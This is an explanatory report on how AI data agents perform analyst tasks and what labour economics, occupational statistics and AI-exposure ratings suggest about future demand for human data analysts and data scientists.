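# AI automation of data-science and analyst work and its effect on the demand for human analysts

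## What analysts and data scientists do, and how AI agents do the same steps

Data analysts and data scientists answer questions from recorded data. A shop chain may want to know which products lose money, or a hospital may want to know which patients will probably return within a month. The analyst finds the records, organizes them, works out an answer and explains it to whoever asked. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do a good deal of this. They write database queries and code, which other software runs. Companies may therefore need fewer analysts, get more out of the ones they have, or hire different kinds of analysts.

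An analyst is anyone whose main work is answering questions from data, including data analysts and data scientists. A data agent is a language model that plans an analysis, runs queries and code, reads the results and revises its work. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi, 2025) distinguishes agents from earlier assistants by who decides the order of the steps. A person using an assistant asks for one thing at a time and decides how far to rely on each reply, while an agent chooses its own sequence of actions.

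Substitution means that AI does work for which a company would otherwise pay an analyst. Augmentation means that AI raises what an analyst can produce while the analyst stays in charge of the work. The same software can do either. If a marketing manager puts a question to an agent and never contacts the data team, that is substitution. If an analyst uses the agent to get through ten requests in a week that used to have room for four, that is augmentation, at least until the company decides how many analysts it wants at the new pace. (Some researchers use the second word differently. In the SAMR model, a ladder of technological change that Testini and colleagues adopt, augmentation still means that the machine takes over the task, only with some improvement in how the task works.)

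### Analysts in official statistics

Governments classify this work differently, which affects any count of analysts. The United States has no official occupation called "data analyst". Its nearest category is data scientists, who turn raw data into meaningful information with programming languages and visualisation software. O*NET, the Department of Labor's occupational database, files business intelligence analysts under the same code. According to O*NET's *Business Intelligence Analysts*, they query data repositories and produce periodic reports, with job titles ranging from business analyst to market intelligence consultant.

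The table lists that category and the ones closest to it, with job counts and pay for May 2025 from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026).

| US occupation | Jobs | Median hourly pay | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientists | 262,440 | $57.80 | Draw information from raw data with code, models and charts |
| Statisticians | 29,030 | $50.79 | Analyse data with statistical methods |
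| Financial and investment analysts | 361,980 | $49.40 | Advise on spending money for profit |
| Management analysts | 898,280 | $48.97 | Recommend better ways to run an organisation |
| Operations research analysts | 108,510 | $42.76 | Apply mathematics and logic to complex problems |
| Market research analysts and marketing specialists | 899,580 | $37.87 | Study consumers and markets to judge likely sales |

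Defined narrowly, the American profession has about 262,000 members, but counting all six rows brings it to 2.56 million, many of whom spend most of their week on something other than data. Even the narrow category is a mixture. Median pay for data scientists was $120,230 in 2025, but O*NET's *National Wages* puts the bottom tenth at $67,240 or less and the top tenth at $199,130 or more, a threefold spread. Seniority and industry account for some of that spread, and some probably comes from counting people who maintain weekly reports together with people who build prediction systems.

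Britain treats data analysts and data scientists as separate occupations at different skill levels. Skills England's *Data analyst* gives that job its own code and places it at level 4 (below a full degree), with a median salary of £33,977. Skills England's *Data scientist* places that job at level 6 (a bachelor's degree), in a group with actuaries, economists and statisticians, with a median salary of £49,873. Australia also separates the two by type of work, but puts them at the same skill level. In the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *2232 Data Professionals* (2024), data analysts interpret data and report on it, while data scientists create algorithms and statistical models. Data engineers, who build the systems that move and store data, and data architects, who design them, have their own entries.

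If AI removed reporting jobs while modelling jobs multiplied, the American figures would combine both changes in a single number, and that number might hardly change.

### One request, as a person handles it

Descriptions of the work differ in detail but list the steps in much the same order. The best known, CRISP-DM (the Cross Industry Standard Process for Data Mining, from 2000), starts with understanding the business, then moves to understanding and preparing the data, modelling, evaluation and deployment. Testini and colleagues follow a 2019 revision by Martínez-Plumed and others, who objected that many projects begin without a fixed goal and added exploratory activities, such as looking for questions worth asking, and activities for managing data. The official American task list, O*NET's *Data Scientists*, also runs from identifying business problems to recommending solutions to decision-makers.

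Answering a single request involves eight stages: framing the question, finding and cleaning the data, querying, exploring, modelling, checking, explaining, and taking responsibility for the answer. For example, the sales director of a chain of homeware shops might ask the data team why sales in the northern region fell 8% last month.

The sentence leaves several things unclear. "Sales" could mean orders, deliveries or invoices, with or without refunds and tax. "Fell" needs a comparison, and in a seasonal trade, comparing with the month before will give a different answer from comparing with the same month last year. The analyst also needs to know what the director plans to do next, since a decision to cut the region's budget deserves more care than a line on a slide. No database holds this information, so the analyst asks the director or already knows from working with them. Skills England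 puts this work first among a data scientist's skills, describing it as clarifying an organisation's problems and turning them into ones that can be answered with data.

The analyst next looks for the records in the company's data warehouse, the central database where it keeps records for analysis. The warehouse copies them every night from the tills, the website and the accounting system. Two tables look right, `sales_daily` and `orders`. The analyst picks `orders` because everyone on the team remembers, though nobody wrote it down, that `sales_daily` lost its website sales when the company changed supplier in the spring. The analyst then cleans the data by taking out the test transactions that staff ring up on a new till, removing duplicates and correcting a mistyped shop code.

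To get the totals the analyst writes a query in SQL, the language in which people and programs put questions to databases:

```
SELECT month, SUM(net_amount)
FROM orders JOIN shops USING (shop_id)
WHERE region = 'North' AND shops.is_current
GROUP BY month
```

This step matches each order to its shop, keeps the orders from northern shops, and adds up their sales by month. The totals are $5.0 million for the month before last and $4.6 million for last month, so the 8% drop is real, at least in the records.

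Exploring means breaking that difference into parts to find where it comes from. Sales are the number of orders times the average value of an order. Orders dropped from 100,000 to 92,000 and the average stayed at $50, so customers bought less often but spent the same amount each time. Splitting sales by shop shows that the loss is all at the Duluth shop, which normally takes about $22,000 a day and has no records for twenty days.

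A twenty-day gap in a shop's sales records has at least three possible explanations. The shop was closed, its tills failed to send their records, or the overnight copy lost them. The company lost money only if the shop was closed, but all three cases look the same in the data warehouse. The analyst phones the shop manager, who explains that a burst pipe closed the shop until the 27th. This is a simple example of domain judgement, which means knowing the business well enough to decide what to measure, which records to trust and whether a result makes sense, and knowing whom to ask.

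To estimate what the closure cost, the analyst needs a model of what sales would have been without the burst pipe. A simple one, fitted to three years of daily sales with terms for weekday, season and holidays, puts Duluth's lost sales at $440,000. It also shows that a shop half an hour away sold $40,000 more than expected, presumably to Duluth's customers. That would make the net loss $400,000, which is the whole 8%. The analyst still needs to check the marketing team's calendar, because if the second shop ran a promotion that month, the extra $40,000 may have nothing to do with the pipe.

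The analyst then goes back over all of this work to check it, including whether the warehouse total matches the finance department's accounts and whether the result holds if refunds are treated differently. Next, the analyst explains the result, which for a busy director means three sentences and a chart. Someone also has to take responsibility for the result. If the company claims the $400,000 from its insurer and the insurer disputes the figure, the analyst will have to defend each step.

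### The same request, as a data agent handles it

A language model alone only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program runs the queries and code it writes and feeds the output back to it as new text. *Large Language Model-based Data Science Agent* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that most single-agent systems for data work follow a pattern called ReAct, in which the model writes some reasoning, takes an action, reads the result, and repeats until it has something to report. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual parts of an agent: a profile that sets its role and manner, a memory that keeps track of what has happened, a planning module that breaks the task into steps, and an action module that calls the tools.

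Given the director's question, the agent typically begins by reading each table's name, its columns, their data types and any notes the company has attached. In a large warehouse, a search step first picks out the tables that look relevant. The agent then uses these descriptions to turn the question into a query, a task researchers call text-to-SQL. An agent that has only the descriptions could very reasonably choose `sales_daily`, which is the wrong table.

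Companies try to prevent this with a semantic layer, a set of agreed definitions, such as what counts as revenue, through which people and agents send their queries. If the layer defines net revenue as invoices less refunds, before tax, from the `orders` table, neither an agent nor a new employee has to guess. Writing the layer and keeping it up to date is itself analysts' work.

The agent then plans to confirm the fall, split it by shop, product and channel, compare it with earlier years, and write up the results. Some systems follow a fixed sequence, while others revise the plan as results come in. Rahman and colleagues note that data work favours flexible systems because late findings often send the analysis back to an earlier step. In this example, Duluth's blank would send the agent back.

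Suppose the agent's first query filters the `orders` table for the northern region, and the database returns an error because that table has no region column. The error message goes back into the model's input. The model then rechecks the table descriptions, finds the region in the `shops` table, joins the two tables and reruns the query. This loop of running, reading the error and revising is much of what separates an agent from an assistant that only writes the query and leaves the person to discover that it fails.

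Other mistakes produce no error message. The `shops` table keeps history, so a shop that has changed its manager appears in it twice, and a query that doesn't select only the current row counts every order from that shop twice. The analyst included the condition `is_current` in the query above because they had made this mistake before. An agent can catch the mistake by comparing its total with a figure it knows to be right or by checking whether the join added rows, but it has to think of doing so without an error message to prompt it.

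Many designs add a second model for this reason. Wang and colleagues describe some that pair a planner, which decides what to do, with an executor, which does it. Others pair a coder with a reviewer, which criticises the coder's work either at each step or only at the end. A reviewer could well catch the double counting. It would be less likely to catch the choice of `sales_daily`, because it reads the same table descriptions as the coder and nothing in them is wrong.

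Agents are well suited to exploration. They can check every combination of shop, product, channel and week with little effort, whereas a person with other requests waiting stops after a few. However, among several hundred combinations, a few will show a steep fall by chance. Agents also don't have to explore the way people do. Testini and colleagues point out that a model that can read a large table directly may not need the charts an analyst would draw. They borrow an example from a 2023 paper on automation by Frey and Osborne, in which electric light replaced lamplighters without anyone building robots to climb lampposts.

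So the agent finds Duluth quickly, but then it reaches the blank. If the company has connected it only to the warehouse, a careful agent reports the three possible explanations and recommends calling the shop, instead of picking "temporary closure" and stating it as fact. Rahman and colleagues describe the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. An agent connected to the maintenance department's job list might find the plumber's visit on its own. How much knowledge is "not in the data" therefore depends partly on how much a company writes down and lets its software read. The spring change of supplier could have been recorded in a note on the table, but the director's reasons for asking are less likely to be in a file.

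Rahman and colleagues surveyed 45 data agents across six stages of a project and found that most concentrated on exploration, charts and modelling, with little support for understanding the business at the start or for deploying and monitoring the result at the end. Over 90% had no explicit mechanisms for trust and safety. The systems date from 2025 or earlier, and many were research prototypes that ran in closed notebooks, so the survey is a poor guide to how well newer agents run queries. Age is a less convincing explanation for the uneven coverage, because a prototype working on a downloaded table has no business context to learn about.

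Testini and colleagues cite a scale of autonomy on which an agent may consult a person at every step, only when it finishes, or not at all. Whichever level a company chooses, the insurer's objections in the final stage will go to a person. That will be the analyst if one checked the agent's work or, if the director asked the agent directly, the director, who may not know that the `shops` table keeps history.

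### Spreadsheets, dashboards and AutoML

Software has taken over parts of this work before. A 1984 article by the journalist Steven Levy, which Simply Statistics' *Spreadsheets* (2016) revisits, described paper ledger sheets as tedious to make and update, a chore for accountants, junior analysts or secretaries. VisiCalc, the first successful spreadsheet program, and its rivals took over part of that work. According to a report on the US public radio station WFAE (2015), spreadsheets replaced many bookkeepers and accounting clerks, but the number of accountants rose because clients who could have a calculation redone in seconds began to ask what would happen if they hired more staff or cut a price. The BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything* cites the *Planet Money* podcast's count of 400,000 fewer accounting clerks in the United States than in 1980, and 600,000 more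 accountants.

People who expect AI to be good for analysts often cite this story. It shows that demand for calculation can grow when calculation costs less, but not how much of the growth in accountants came from spreadsheets, since the American economy and its tax and reporting rules grew over the same decades. The clerks were also mostly not the people who got the new jobs.

Dashboard software, which draws charts from the warehouse and refreshes them automatically, took over much of the recurring reporting. The director in the example probably saw the 8% on a dashboard. A dashboard shows that a number moved but not why, so a good one can lead to more questions for the data team than it saves them from answering.

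Automated machine learning, or AutoML, handles model building, the part of the job that looked hardest. The user supplies a table and names the column to predict, and the software tries many kinds of model with many settings, scores each on rows that it held back, and keeps the best. Software automated this step before others that seem simpler. Testini and colleagues explain why using a 2021 paper by Bie and others, which sorts data-science tasks by how open-ended they are and how much they depend on knowledge of the field. Model building is low on both, because once somebody has chosen the target and prepared the table, "better" means a higher score. Deciding that Duluth's blank means a closed shop depends much more on knowledge of the field.

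In January 2017, with AutoML on the rise, the research firm Gartner (2017) forecast that software would automate more than 40% of data science tasks by 2020. Fewer data scientists could then do the same work, though every advanced project would still need one or two. Gartner also expected that by 2019 "citizen data scientists", people who build analytical models but whose main job lies elsewhere, would produce a larger amount of advanced analysis than professional data scientists.

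The profession grew, whatever share of its tasks the tools took over. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 105,980 data scientists in May 2021, with a median salary of $100,910 a year, and about two and a half times as many in May 2025. The growth is surely real, but its size is uncertain. In May 2020 the Bureau reported only a combined category of data scientists and miscellaneous other mathematical occupations, with 59,680 jobs. Much of the near doubling over the following year probably came from employers and statisticians moving people into a new occupation code, and some of that may have continued afterwards. The growth is also consistent with Gartner's forecast, which was that each piece of work would need less labour and did not cover how much work companies would want.

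In *Employment Projections* (2026), published in August, the Bureau of Labor Statistics still projects that the number of data scientists will grow by 34.6% between 2025 and 2035, compared with 3.5% for all occupations. Only nurse practitioners and solar panel installers are projected to grow faster. But the Bureau's method extends historical relationships forward and assumes that technology will advance at about its past pace. The Bureau warns that its methods "are unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster.

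## Economic theory: whether cheaper analysis means fewer analysts

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects job growth for data scientists by extending past trends, but those trends can't show what happens when software takes over half the labour in an analysis. Economists usually approach that question with the task model, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo did most to develop. The model treats a job as a list of tasks. The company needs every task done and gives each one to whichever is cheaper, a worker or a machine.

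When machines improve, they take over some tasks, and each unit of output needs fewer hours of labour. Economists call this displacement. Output also gets cheaper, so customers buy more of it, which creates more work in the tasks people still do. New tasks appear as well, which Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) call reinstatement in *Automation and New Tasks*. New tasks always raise the demand for labour, whereas automation can raise or lower it. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of American employment over the three decades before their paper to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

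The worst case for workers is a machine that is only slightly cheaper than they are. Companies still adopt it, but output hardly gets cheaper, so demand grows too little to make up for the lost work. Acemoglu calls this "so-so automation", according to *AI and jobs*, a review by Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025). The review also lists data scientists, alongside app developers and drone pilots, as an example of new work that technology creates. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) concludes that such work earns a premium because it calls for expertise that few people have yet. Maintaining a semantic layer that agents can query may be work of this kind for analysts.

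The basic model compares the economy before and after a change. It assumes that displaced workers find other jobs at once, perhaps for less pay, so it leaves out the months of unemployment between jobs.

### A rule for analyst hours

A short formula puts numbers on the balance between displacement and cheaper output. Suppose that agents take over a share s of the hours in an analysis, and that instructing them and checking their work adds back a share v. Each analysis then needs 1 − s + v times as much analyst time as before. Suppose also that its price falls in proportion. Demand elasticity, e, is the percentage rise in analyses wanted when their price falls by one per cent, so the number of analyses changes by the factor (1 − s + v)^(−e). Multiplying the time per analysis by the number of analyses gives the change in total analyst hours:

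```
(1 − s + v)^(1 − e)
```

A hypothetical data team does ten analyses a month at ten hours each. Agents remove six hours of the team's work from each analysis (s = 0.6) and add back one (v = 0.1), leaving five. The table shows the monthly result for three values of e. In the last column, managers send 30% of the requests directly to an agent instead of the team.

| Demand elasticity | Analyses wanted | Analyst hours | Analyst hours if 30% of requests bypass the team |
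|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 10 | 100 | – |
| e = 0.5 | 14 | 71 | 49 |
| e = 1 | 20 | 100 | 70 |
| e = 1.5 | 28 | 141 | 99 |

At e = 1, the extra analyses use up exactly the time that agents save. The team has less work than before if e is below 1 and more if it is above 1. The values of s and v affect only the size of the change. This is the reasoning behind the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal.

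The assumption about price is the weakest part. Most analysts work inside companies that don't charge managers for each analysis, so the main burden on a manager is the wait. An executive decides how many analysts there are by setting the data team's budget once a year. That executive may see a team working twice as fast and cut it in half, even if managers would have asked for three times as much analysis. So for an internal team, e also depends on budgeting.

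At e = 1.5, bypassing cancels the whole 41% gain, and it raises the elasticity needed to keep hours level from 1 to about 1.5. Some evidence from freelance work is consistent with bypassing. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, compared Upwork's job posts in the first halves of 2025 and 2026. The share of posts in "Data Analysis & Testing" fell by 0.29 percentage points to 0.78%, a drop of more than a quarter. The share in "Data Extraction/ETL" (moving data between systems) fell by the same amount to 0.37%, a drop of more than two fifths.

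Clients may be giving these jobs to AI agents, but the jobs' share could also have fallen because other categories grew. Data analysis made up only 0.41% of the ChatGPT conversations in the sample, so it isn't clear that clients were doing this work there. Across 63 categories over a longer period, those more common on ChatGPT tended to lose share on Upwork, but 20 categories went against this pattern.

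*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026), which simulates a whole labour market where AI workers apply for jobs alongside people, also suggests that an elasticity of just over 1 isn't enough. At an elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points, mostly because companies hire fewer people and partly because of layoffs. The rise is 0.7 points at an elasticity of 4 and 0.3 at 8. AI ends up doing about a third of the work in every case. The formula gives a lower threshold because it assumes that each additional analysis needs as much human time as the others, while in the simulation AI workers also fill some of the new positions.

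### When agents do nearly everything

If e is above 1, the formula gives an absurd result near full automation. A team that spent 36 seconds on each analysis would work 32 times as many hours as it did before agents, and its hours would keep growing as the time per analysis fell further.

The mistake is to assume that the price falls in proportion to human hours, even though the agents cost money too. Suppose the ten-hour analysis used to cost $600 in analysts' time and the agents' fee is $30, or 5% of that. The price cannot fall below $30, however little time people spend. At e = 1.5, this limits demand to about 890 analyses a month, compared with the original ten.

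| Analyst time per analysis | Monthly hours by the formula | Monthly hours with a $30 agent fee |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 141 | 123 |
| 1 hour | 316 | 172 |
| 6 minutes | 1,000 | 68 |
| 36 seconds | 3,162 | 9 |

With the fee included, analyst hours rise as the human time per analysis falls to one hour, then decline, dropping below the original 100 at about ten minutes per analysis. A higher e raises the limit on demand and delays the decline but doesn't prevent it, because the number of analyses stays limited while the human time each one takes approaches zero.

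The fee can also rise. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz notes that Anthropic launched Fable 5 in July 2026 at $50 per million output tokens (the word fragments AI companies charge for), twice the price of Opus 5. If the fee in the example doubled to $60, analyst hours would peak at 122 instead of 172. Expensive agents can therefore hurt analysts as well as help them, because they also make analysis more expensive.

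In this calculation, demand can grow for years while the time per analysis shrinks, until further shrinkage starts to remove jobs. A team can't tell from rising hours alone which side of the peak it is on. Four arguments bear on whether human time per analysis will shrink that far and what the remaining time will be worth.

### The steps that remain

In *O-Ring Automation* (2026), Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argue that when software takes over some of a series of linked tasks, the tasks still done by people become more valuable. They build on a 1993 theory by Michael Kremer, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. The model multiplies the qualities of the tasks together instead of adding them up, because one badly done task can ruin the whole result.

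In the model that the economist Alex Imas works through in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, a worker divides the day evenly among tasks, and the quality of each task rises in proportion to the time spent on it. When software takes over some tasks, the worker spends longer on the others and does them better.

Suppose each of the eight stages of a request, from framing the question to taking responsibility for the answer, has a quality of 1, and output is the product of those qualities. If agents take over four stages at the same quality, the analyst has twice as long for each of the other four, which raises their quality to 2. Output then rises by 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or sixteen times. Even if the agents did their four stages only half as well as the analyst had, output would be no lower than before.

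Sixteen is far too high because of the assumption about time. Phoning the Duluth shop for ten minutes instead of five doesn't make the answer twice as good. Extra time probably helps with framing a question, which analysts often rush, and adds almost nothing to a single phone call.

Tests in other kinds of work support the main idea that human steps limit the gains from faster machine steps. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools had large effects on how much code developers wrote but smaller effects at the release stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, where zero would mean that the two had to be used in fixed proportions. At 0.25, extra AI effort makes up for very little missing human effort.

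An older wave of AI had a similar effect at the level of whole companies. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) measured how exposed each occupation's tasks were to AI between 2010 and 2023. Higher average exposure reduced demand for an occupation's labour, but the loss was smaller when exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, because workers could shift their effort to the others. Total employment hardly changed. However, most of that period was before data agents existed, and today's agents affect many of an analyst's tasks at once.

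The order of the steps matters too. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) find that AI tends to take over runs of neighbouring steps, and that it does a smaller share of a job when the steps it could do are scattered. Querying, exploring and modelling form such a run in the middle of an analyst's work. The call to the Duluth shop interrupts this run unless the agent can read the maintenance records.

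The chain argument also gives companies a reason to eliminate jobs. Automating a task has a fixed cost, and Imas points out that the return is higher when the task is the last one a person still does, because the company can then stop paying the salary. By that reasoning, someone who only refreshes weekly reports is more at risk than an analyst who covers all eight stages, even if AI can do the same share of both jobs. A reader of Imas's article went further, arguing that workers in such a chain would become more and more valuable until companies automated the last step, and then lose their jobs almost overnight. In Gans and Goldfarb's own model, companies also automate in jumps, because automating one task changes the return to automating the others.

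Automation can make the work left to analysts more valuable without increasing the number of analysts. If each analyst produces more and companies want only slightly more analysis, companies employ fewer analysts and pay them more.

### Judgement

Gans and Goldfarb made a related argument with Ajay Agrawal before language models could query a database. They describe AI as making prediction cheap, and by prediction they mean filling in missing information, such as what a shop in Duluth would have sold if a pipe hadn't burst. When something gets cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable, as cheaper printers make ink more valuable. People use prediction with judgement, which means knowing how much each outcome is worth and how bad each mistake would be. Once a forecast costs almost nothing, the company will forecast sales for every shop, and somebody has to decide what to do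 about each one.

Their term "judgement" is narrower than domain judgement. Knowing that `sales_daily` no longer includes website sales is domain judgement, but a note on the table could supply that fact, and it has little to do with what the company wants. So their argument doesn't show that this kind of knowledge will keep its value.

The argument also doesn't establish whose judgement becomes more valuable. The sales director knows better than the analyst what a wrong decision about the northern region would cost. Cheap prediction could therefore make directors more valuable and analysts, who used to supply the predictions, less so. The argument favours analysts who also decide what to measure, but gives little reason to expect more demand for those who only report the numbers.

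*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that agents that plan, act and learn are increasingly taking over the judgement that these models reserve for people. An agent that asks the director what the decision is, reads the budget and proposes a course of action already exercises some of that judgement.

### Pay, and which tasks go

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, consider which tasks automation removes, whereas the formula above includes only the number of hours removed. In their model, each worker does all of the occupation's remaining tasks. If software automates the easy tasks, the remaining work is harder and fewer people qualify, so pay rises and employment falls. If it automates the tasks that required training, more people qualify, so employment rises and pay falls.

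Computers took over routine work from both accounting clerks and stock and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, their number in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Stock and inventory clerks lost the expert part of their work, such as checking prices, and kept the counting and shelving. Over the same period, their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. The same pattern holds across 303 occupations.

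In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson apply this to AI. For analysts, the effect on jobs and pay depends on which part of the work counts as expert. If agents take over data cleaning and routine queries and leave people to frame questions and defend answers, analysts would follow the accounting clerks, with fewer jobs and better pay. But many people couldn't become analysts because they couldn't write SQL or fit a model, and agents do both. On that view, a shop manager who understands the business and can instruct an agent now qualifies, and analysts would follow the inventory clerks, with more jobs and lower pay.

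Both could happen in one department if an organisation hired more low-paid people to handle everyday questions and kept a few specialists for contested ones. *Expertise* scores a task by how rare and specialised the words in its description are, so it would probably rate the technical tasks as the expert ones. For example, "regression" is a rare word, while "ask the shop manager" contains only common ones, but in the Duluth case the phone call settled the question.

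The model also assumes that demand elasticity for each occupation's work is above 1. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because clerks became so productive that companies already had all the bookkeeping they wanted. For analysts, this would be the case where e is below 1, which the expertise argument can't rule out because it assumes e is above 1.

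### Checking

In the formula, v is the time people spend instructing and checking agents. If v can't shrink, analyst hours can't collapse. If agents do all ten hours of an analysis but a person still needs one hour to check it, then with the $30 fee and e = 1.5, the team works 172 hours a month, its highest possible total.

Catalini and colleagues argue that checking will become the scarce step. The cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of verifying the result falls slowly, if at all, because it depends on human time and experience. This helps explain why people first adopted AI for chat, images and short pieces of code, which they can check in seconds. In the Duluth case, comparing the warehouse total with the finance department's accounts is quick, but deciding whether the burst pipe or a promotion caused the neighbouring shop's extra $40,000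 takes much longer. Agents can produce hundreds of such claims in the time it takes to examine one.

A shortage of people who can check analyses doesn't guarantee them jobs, because companies can use unchecked work. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to do this, since the savings come immediately while the costs come later and fall partly on others. If the sales director pastes a wrong figure into an insurance claim without checking it, v is zero for that analysis, and the insurer finds the mistake.

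Catalini and colleagues warn that using a second AI to check the first, in order to save human time, creates false confidence because models tend to share blind spots. They also expect automation to reduce the supply of human checkers, because people learn to check by doing the routine work that agents now take over, and experienced staff train their replacements when they write down what they know.

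*Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) sets out the contrary hypothesis, that machine evaluation becomes cheap enough for organisations to check things they never bothered to check before. This requires unmet demand for checking, trust in the evaluator, and integration costs that don't outweigh the savings. These conditions look easy to meet for arithmetic, definitions and duplicated rows, and a second model with access to the finance accounts would catch most such mistakes. Machines will have more trouble with the Duluth promotion if nobody recorded it. Human checking therefore seems likely to narrow towards questions that the company's records can't answer, which is a much smaller job than checking everything.

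### How much more analysis companies would want

People who expect data teams to grow mostly believe that companies want far more analysis than they get. Tunguz expects AI to automate 25–50% of white-collar work, including most SQL writing and charting, but still expects data teams to need more people. In this forecast, marketing, sales, customer support, product and engineering departments will all use AI, and data teams will have to supply and validate the data it needs. Data teams will also test AI products before other departments buy them, then tune and debug them. In the terms of the task model, Tunguz is forecasting reinstatement as much as elastic demand. Venture capitalists make money when companies spend more on software, so Tunguz has an interest in this forecast. Tunguz also doesn't estimate how many people these tasks would occupy.

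James Bessen's *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (2026) gives the best-documented case for job growth, though it concerns software developers rather than analysts. From 2022 to 2025, American software output rose by about 9.3% a year and output per developer by 6.0%, so companies needed more developers, and employment reached a record 2.5 million in February 2026. If the price of software fell as fast as the labour needed to produce it, and nothing else raised demand, these rates would imply a price elasticity of demand of about 1.5. But companies also bought more software for other reasons, so that figure is probably too high.

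Bessen doesn't expect demand to stay elastic forever. In the nineteenth century, machines removed most of the labour from cloth-making, but textile employment grew because people bought much more cloth as it got cheaper. By the middle of the twentieth century people already had plenty of clothes, further price cuts did little to increase sales, and jobs disappeared. Bessen warns that occupations with less elastic demand than software could lose many jobs.

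AI also may not have caused any of the growth in the number of developers. According to the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Federal Reserve economists estimate that employment of software engineers has grown about three percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT's release than it would have without AI. Their method misses the self-employed, who may account for some of the gap. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that app marketplaces gained a moderate number of new apps but total app use didn't rise, which suggests that people's attention limits demand.

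The consultant and blogger Stephan Schmidt (2026) takes the opposing view in *Everyone Gets Jevons Paradox Wrong*, arguing that there will be more software but fewer developers. Schmidt argues that companies run short of good ideas before they run short of developers, and that much of the new software comes from restaurant owners and teachers who never employed a developer and never will. Both points carry over to analysis. A manager can act on only so many findings in a month, and a café owner who asks an agent about Tuesday's sales increases the number of analyses without creating work for analysts.

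A more drastic version covers all office work. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, describes a group it calls "the alarmed", who expect demand for labour to collapse across large parts of the economy within a few years. The group includes technology executives and investors, among them Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic sells the models that would do the work. Such executives benefit when customers believe the models are powerful, just as investors in data software benefit when customers believe data teams will grow.

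No published estimate of e for data analysis seems to exist. The closest figures measure how use of AI models responds to price. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) finds that, among otherwise similar tasks that companies send to Claude through its API, a 1% higher cost goes with 0.29% less use, and calls the estimate preliminary. *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic on OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models, finds that a 10% lower price goes with 0.5–0.7% more use. This figure compares different models, and more expensive models are often better, so it is weak evidence of how use would change if one model's price fell.

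Even the Anthropic figure doesn't show that demand for analysis is inelastic, because the model's fee may be a small part of what an analysis costs. Suppose the fee is a tenth of the full cost and the rest is analysts' time. A 10% cut in the fee then makes the analysis 1% cheaper, and if use rises by 2.9%, the demand elasticity for analysis is 2.9. If nobody spends any time on the result, the fee is the whole cost and the elasticity is 0.29. The measurement is consistent with both values, which imply opposite effects on analysts' jobs under the formula.

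## Which of an analyst's tasks are exposed: expert ratings and records of AI use

The formula for analyst hours depends on s, the share of an analysis that agents take over. Official statistics don't record how analysts divide their time, so economists instead measure exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, or that people already use it for. Some researchers have raters judge every task on an official list. Others sort records of real conversations with AI by the kind of work involved. Data scientists score high on both measures, but neither score can be used directly as s.

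### Ratings of what a model could do

The usual rating method comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. For each of 19,265 tasks from O*NET, the team asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a worker of average skill needs, with no loss of quality. Quality counted as unchanged if whoever received the work wouldn't notice or care that a model had helped.

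Raters gave each task one of three labels. A task has direct exposure if a chatbot alone could halve the time it takes. It has exposure with software if a chatbot wouldn't be enough but a program built around the model would be. Otherwise it has no exposure. The instructions' example of a program built around the model was software that gives a household-goods company fast summaries of its own current records, to help it decide on products and marketing. That is close to the data agent in the homeware example, which raters still had to imagine in early 2023.

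Eloundou and colleagues used the labels to calculate three scores for each occupation. The lower score is the share of tasks with direct exposure, and the upper score adds tasks exposed through software. The middle score counts the software tasks at half weight, because somebody still has to build the software. Based on human raters' labels, the average occupation had a lower score of 14%, a middle score of 30% and an upper score of 46%.

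Jobs close to data analysis scored much higher. Survey researchers had the highest middle score of any occupation, 84%, and financial quantitative analysts reached 100% on the upper score. GPT-4, which rated the same tasks separately, gave 100% to clinical data managers, who look after the records of medical trials. The paper's list of top occupations doesn't include data scientists, but Singulariki, a website that compiles public data on occupations, places them at the 95th percentile on the upper score.

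Occupations where mathematics matters more tended to have lower direct exposure, but much higher exposure once the raters allowed for software. A chatbot of that time could explain a regression and write the code for it, but somebody else had to run the code.

The ratings are rougher than the percentages make them look. People and GPT-4 agreed on direct exposure for 81% of the items they both rated. But each found about 15% of tasks directly exposed, and two raters who each picked 15% at random would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between the human and GPT-4 ratings was 0.22 for the lower score and 0.65 for the upper one. When Eloundou and colleagues gave GPT-4 slightly different instructions, the average middle score fell from 33% to 26%. The human raters were Eloundou and colleagues and people who reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, and they mostly didn't know which occupation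 an activity came from.

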